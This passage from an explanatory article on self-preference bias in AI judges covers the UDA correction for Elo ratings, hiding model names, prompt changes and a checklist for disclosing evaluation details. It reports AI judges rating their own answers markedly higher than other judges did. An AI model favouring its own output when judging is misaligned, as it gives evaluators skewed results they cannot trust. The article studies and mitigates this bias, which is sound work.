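UDA changes how much each comparison counts. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, and a small neural network measures how similar each contestant's answer is to the judge's. The network then adjusts the size of the rating change and replaces the win or loss with a probability. It learns without human labels, by pulling each judge's ratings towards the average across all the judges.

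Zhang and colleagues trained the correction on the tournament of 450,000 judgments and tested it on 100 new prompts with human verdicts. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

But averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave a correlation of 0.89. An organiser who can run all ten should therefore average them. UDA makes more sense for someone who can train it once with a panel and then use a single judge. These correlations cover only ten models, so small differences between them mean little.

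When the network could no longer compare the contestants' answers with the judge's own, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.51. So greater agreement between judges is not evidence of less bias. UDA has no direct equivalent for pointwise scores, because it changes Elo updates.

### Hiding names and changing the prompt

Hiding the models' names did not remove self-preference in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, where the bias was slightly weaker with the names visible. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which visible names reduced self-preference in large models but increased it in smaller ones. People running an evaluation should still hide the names, which takes little effort, and remove any sentence in which a model identifies itself, because a judge could otherwise respond to another model's reputation.

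Prompt changes, such as having the judge analyse each answer separately or consider five dimensions before choosing, are less certain remedies. For scoring, Lagonsin reports that Google recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the scores for accuracy. This may not reduce self-preference if the evaluators are all the same model as one being judged, because Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges marked one criterion at a time.

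Google's guidance also recommends running the same judgment several times and using at least two different models. Repeated runs can expose an ambiguous rubric, but they won't reveal the bias of a judge that favours its own output every time.

### What to disclose

Readers can assess the risk of self-preference only if the organiser publishes enough detail to repeat the main calculations. A report on the evaluation should include:

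- the exact version and settings of each judge, and its relationship to every contestant
- the full prompt, the scale or criteria, whether the judge could declare a tie, and whether it saw any names
- for pairwise comparison, how often each answer won in both orders and how often the verdict reversed
- for scores, each judge's average for its own answers and for others', with wins, ties and losses counted separately
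- the source of the reference judgments, and the judge's rates of false credit for its own answers and for other models'
- the number of prompts, the margins of error, and whether the calculation paired results by prompt
- for a panel, each member's verdicts, the voting rule and the number of missing or unreadable replies
- for human raters, how many judged each answer, how often they agreed, how the organiser settled disagreements, and whether they saw a model's verdict first
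- the final ranking with and without the judge's verdicts on its own answers and its family's, corrected for strictness where necessary.

Missing replies belong on the list because about 9.7% of the judges' outputs in AICET's tests were malformed or absent, and majority voting was sensitive to the gaps. Papers often omit details about human raters too. Hindustan Times cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts. More than half did not report whether their human reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.
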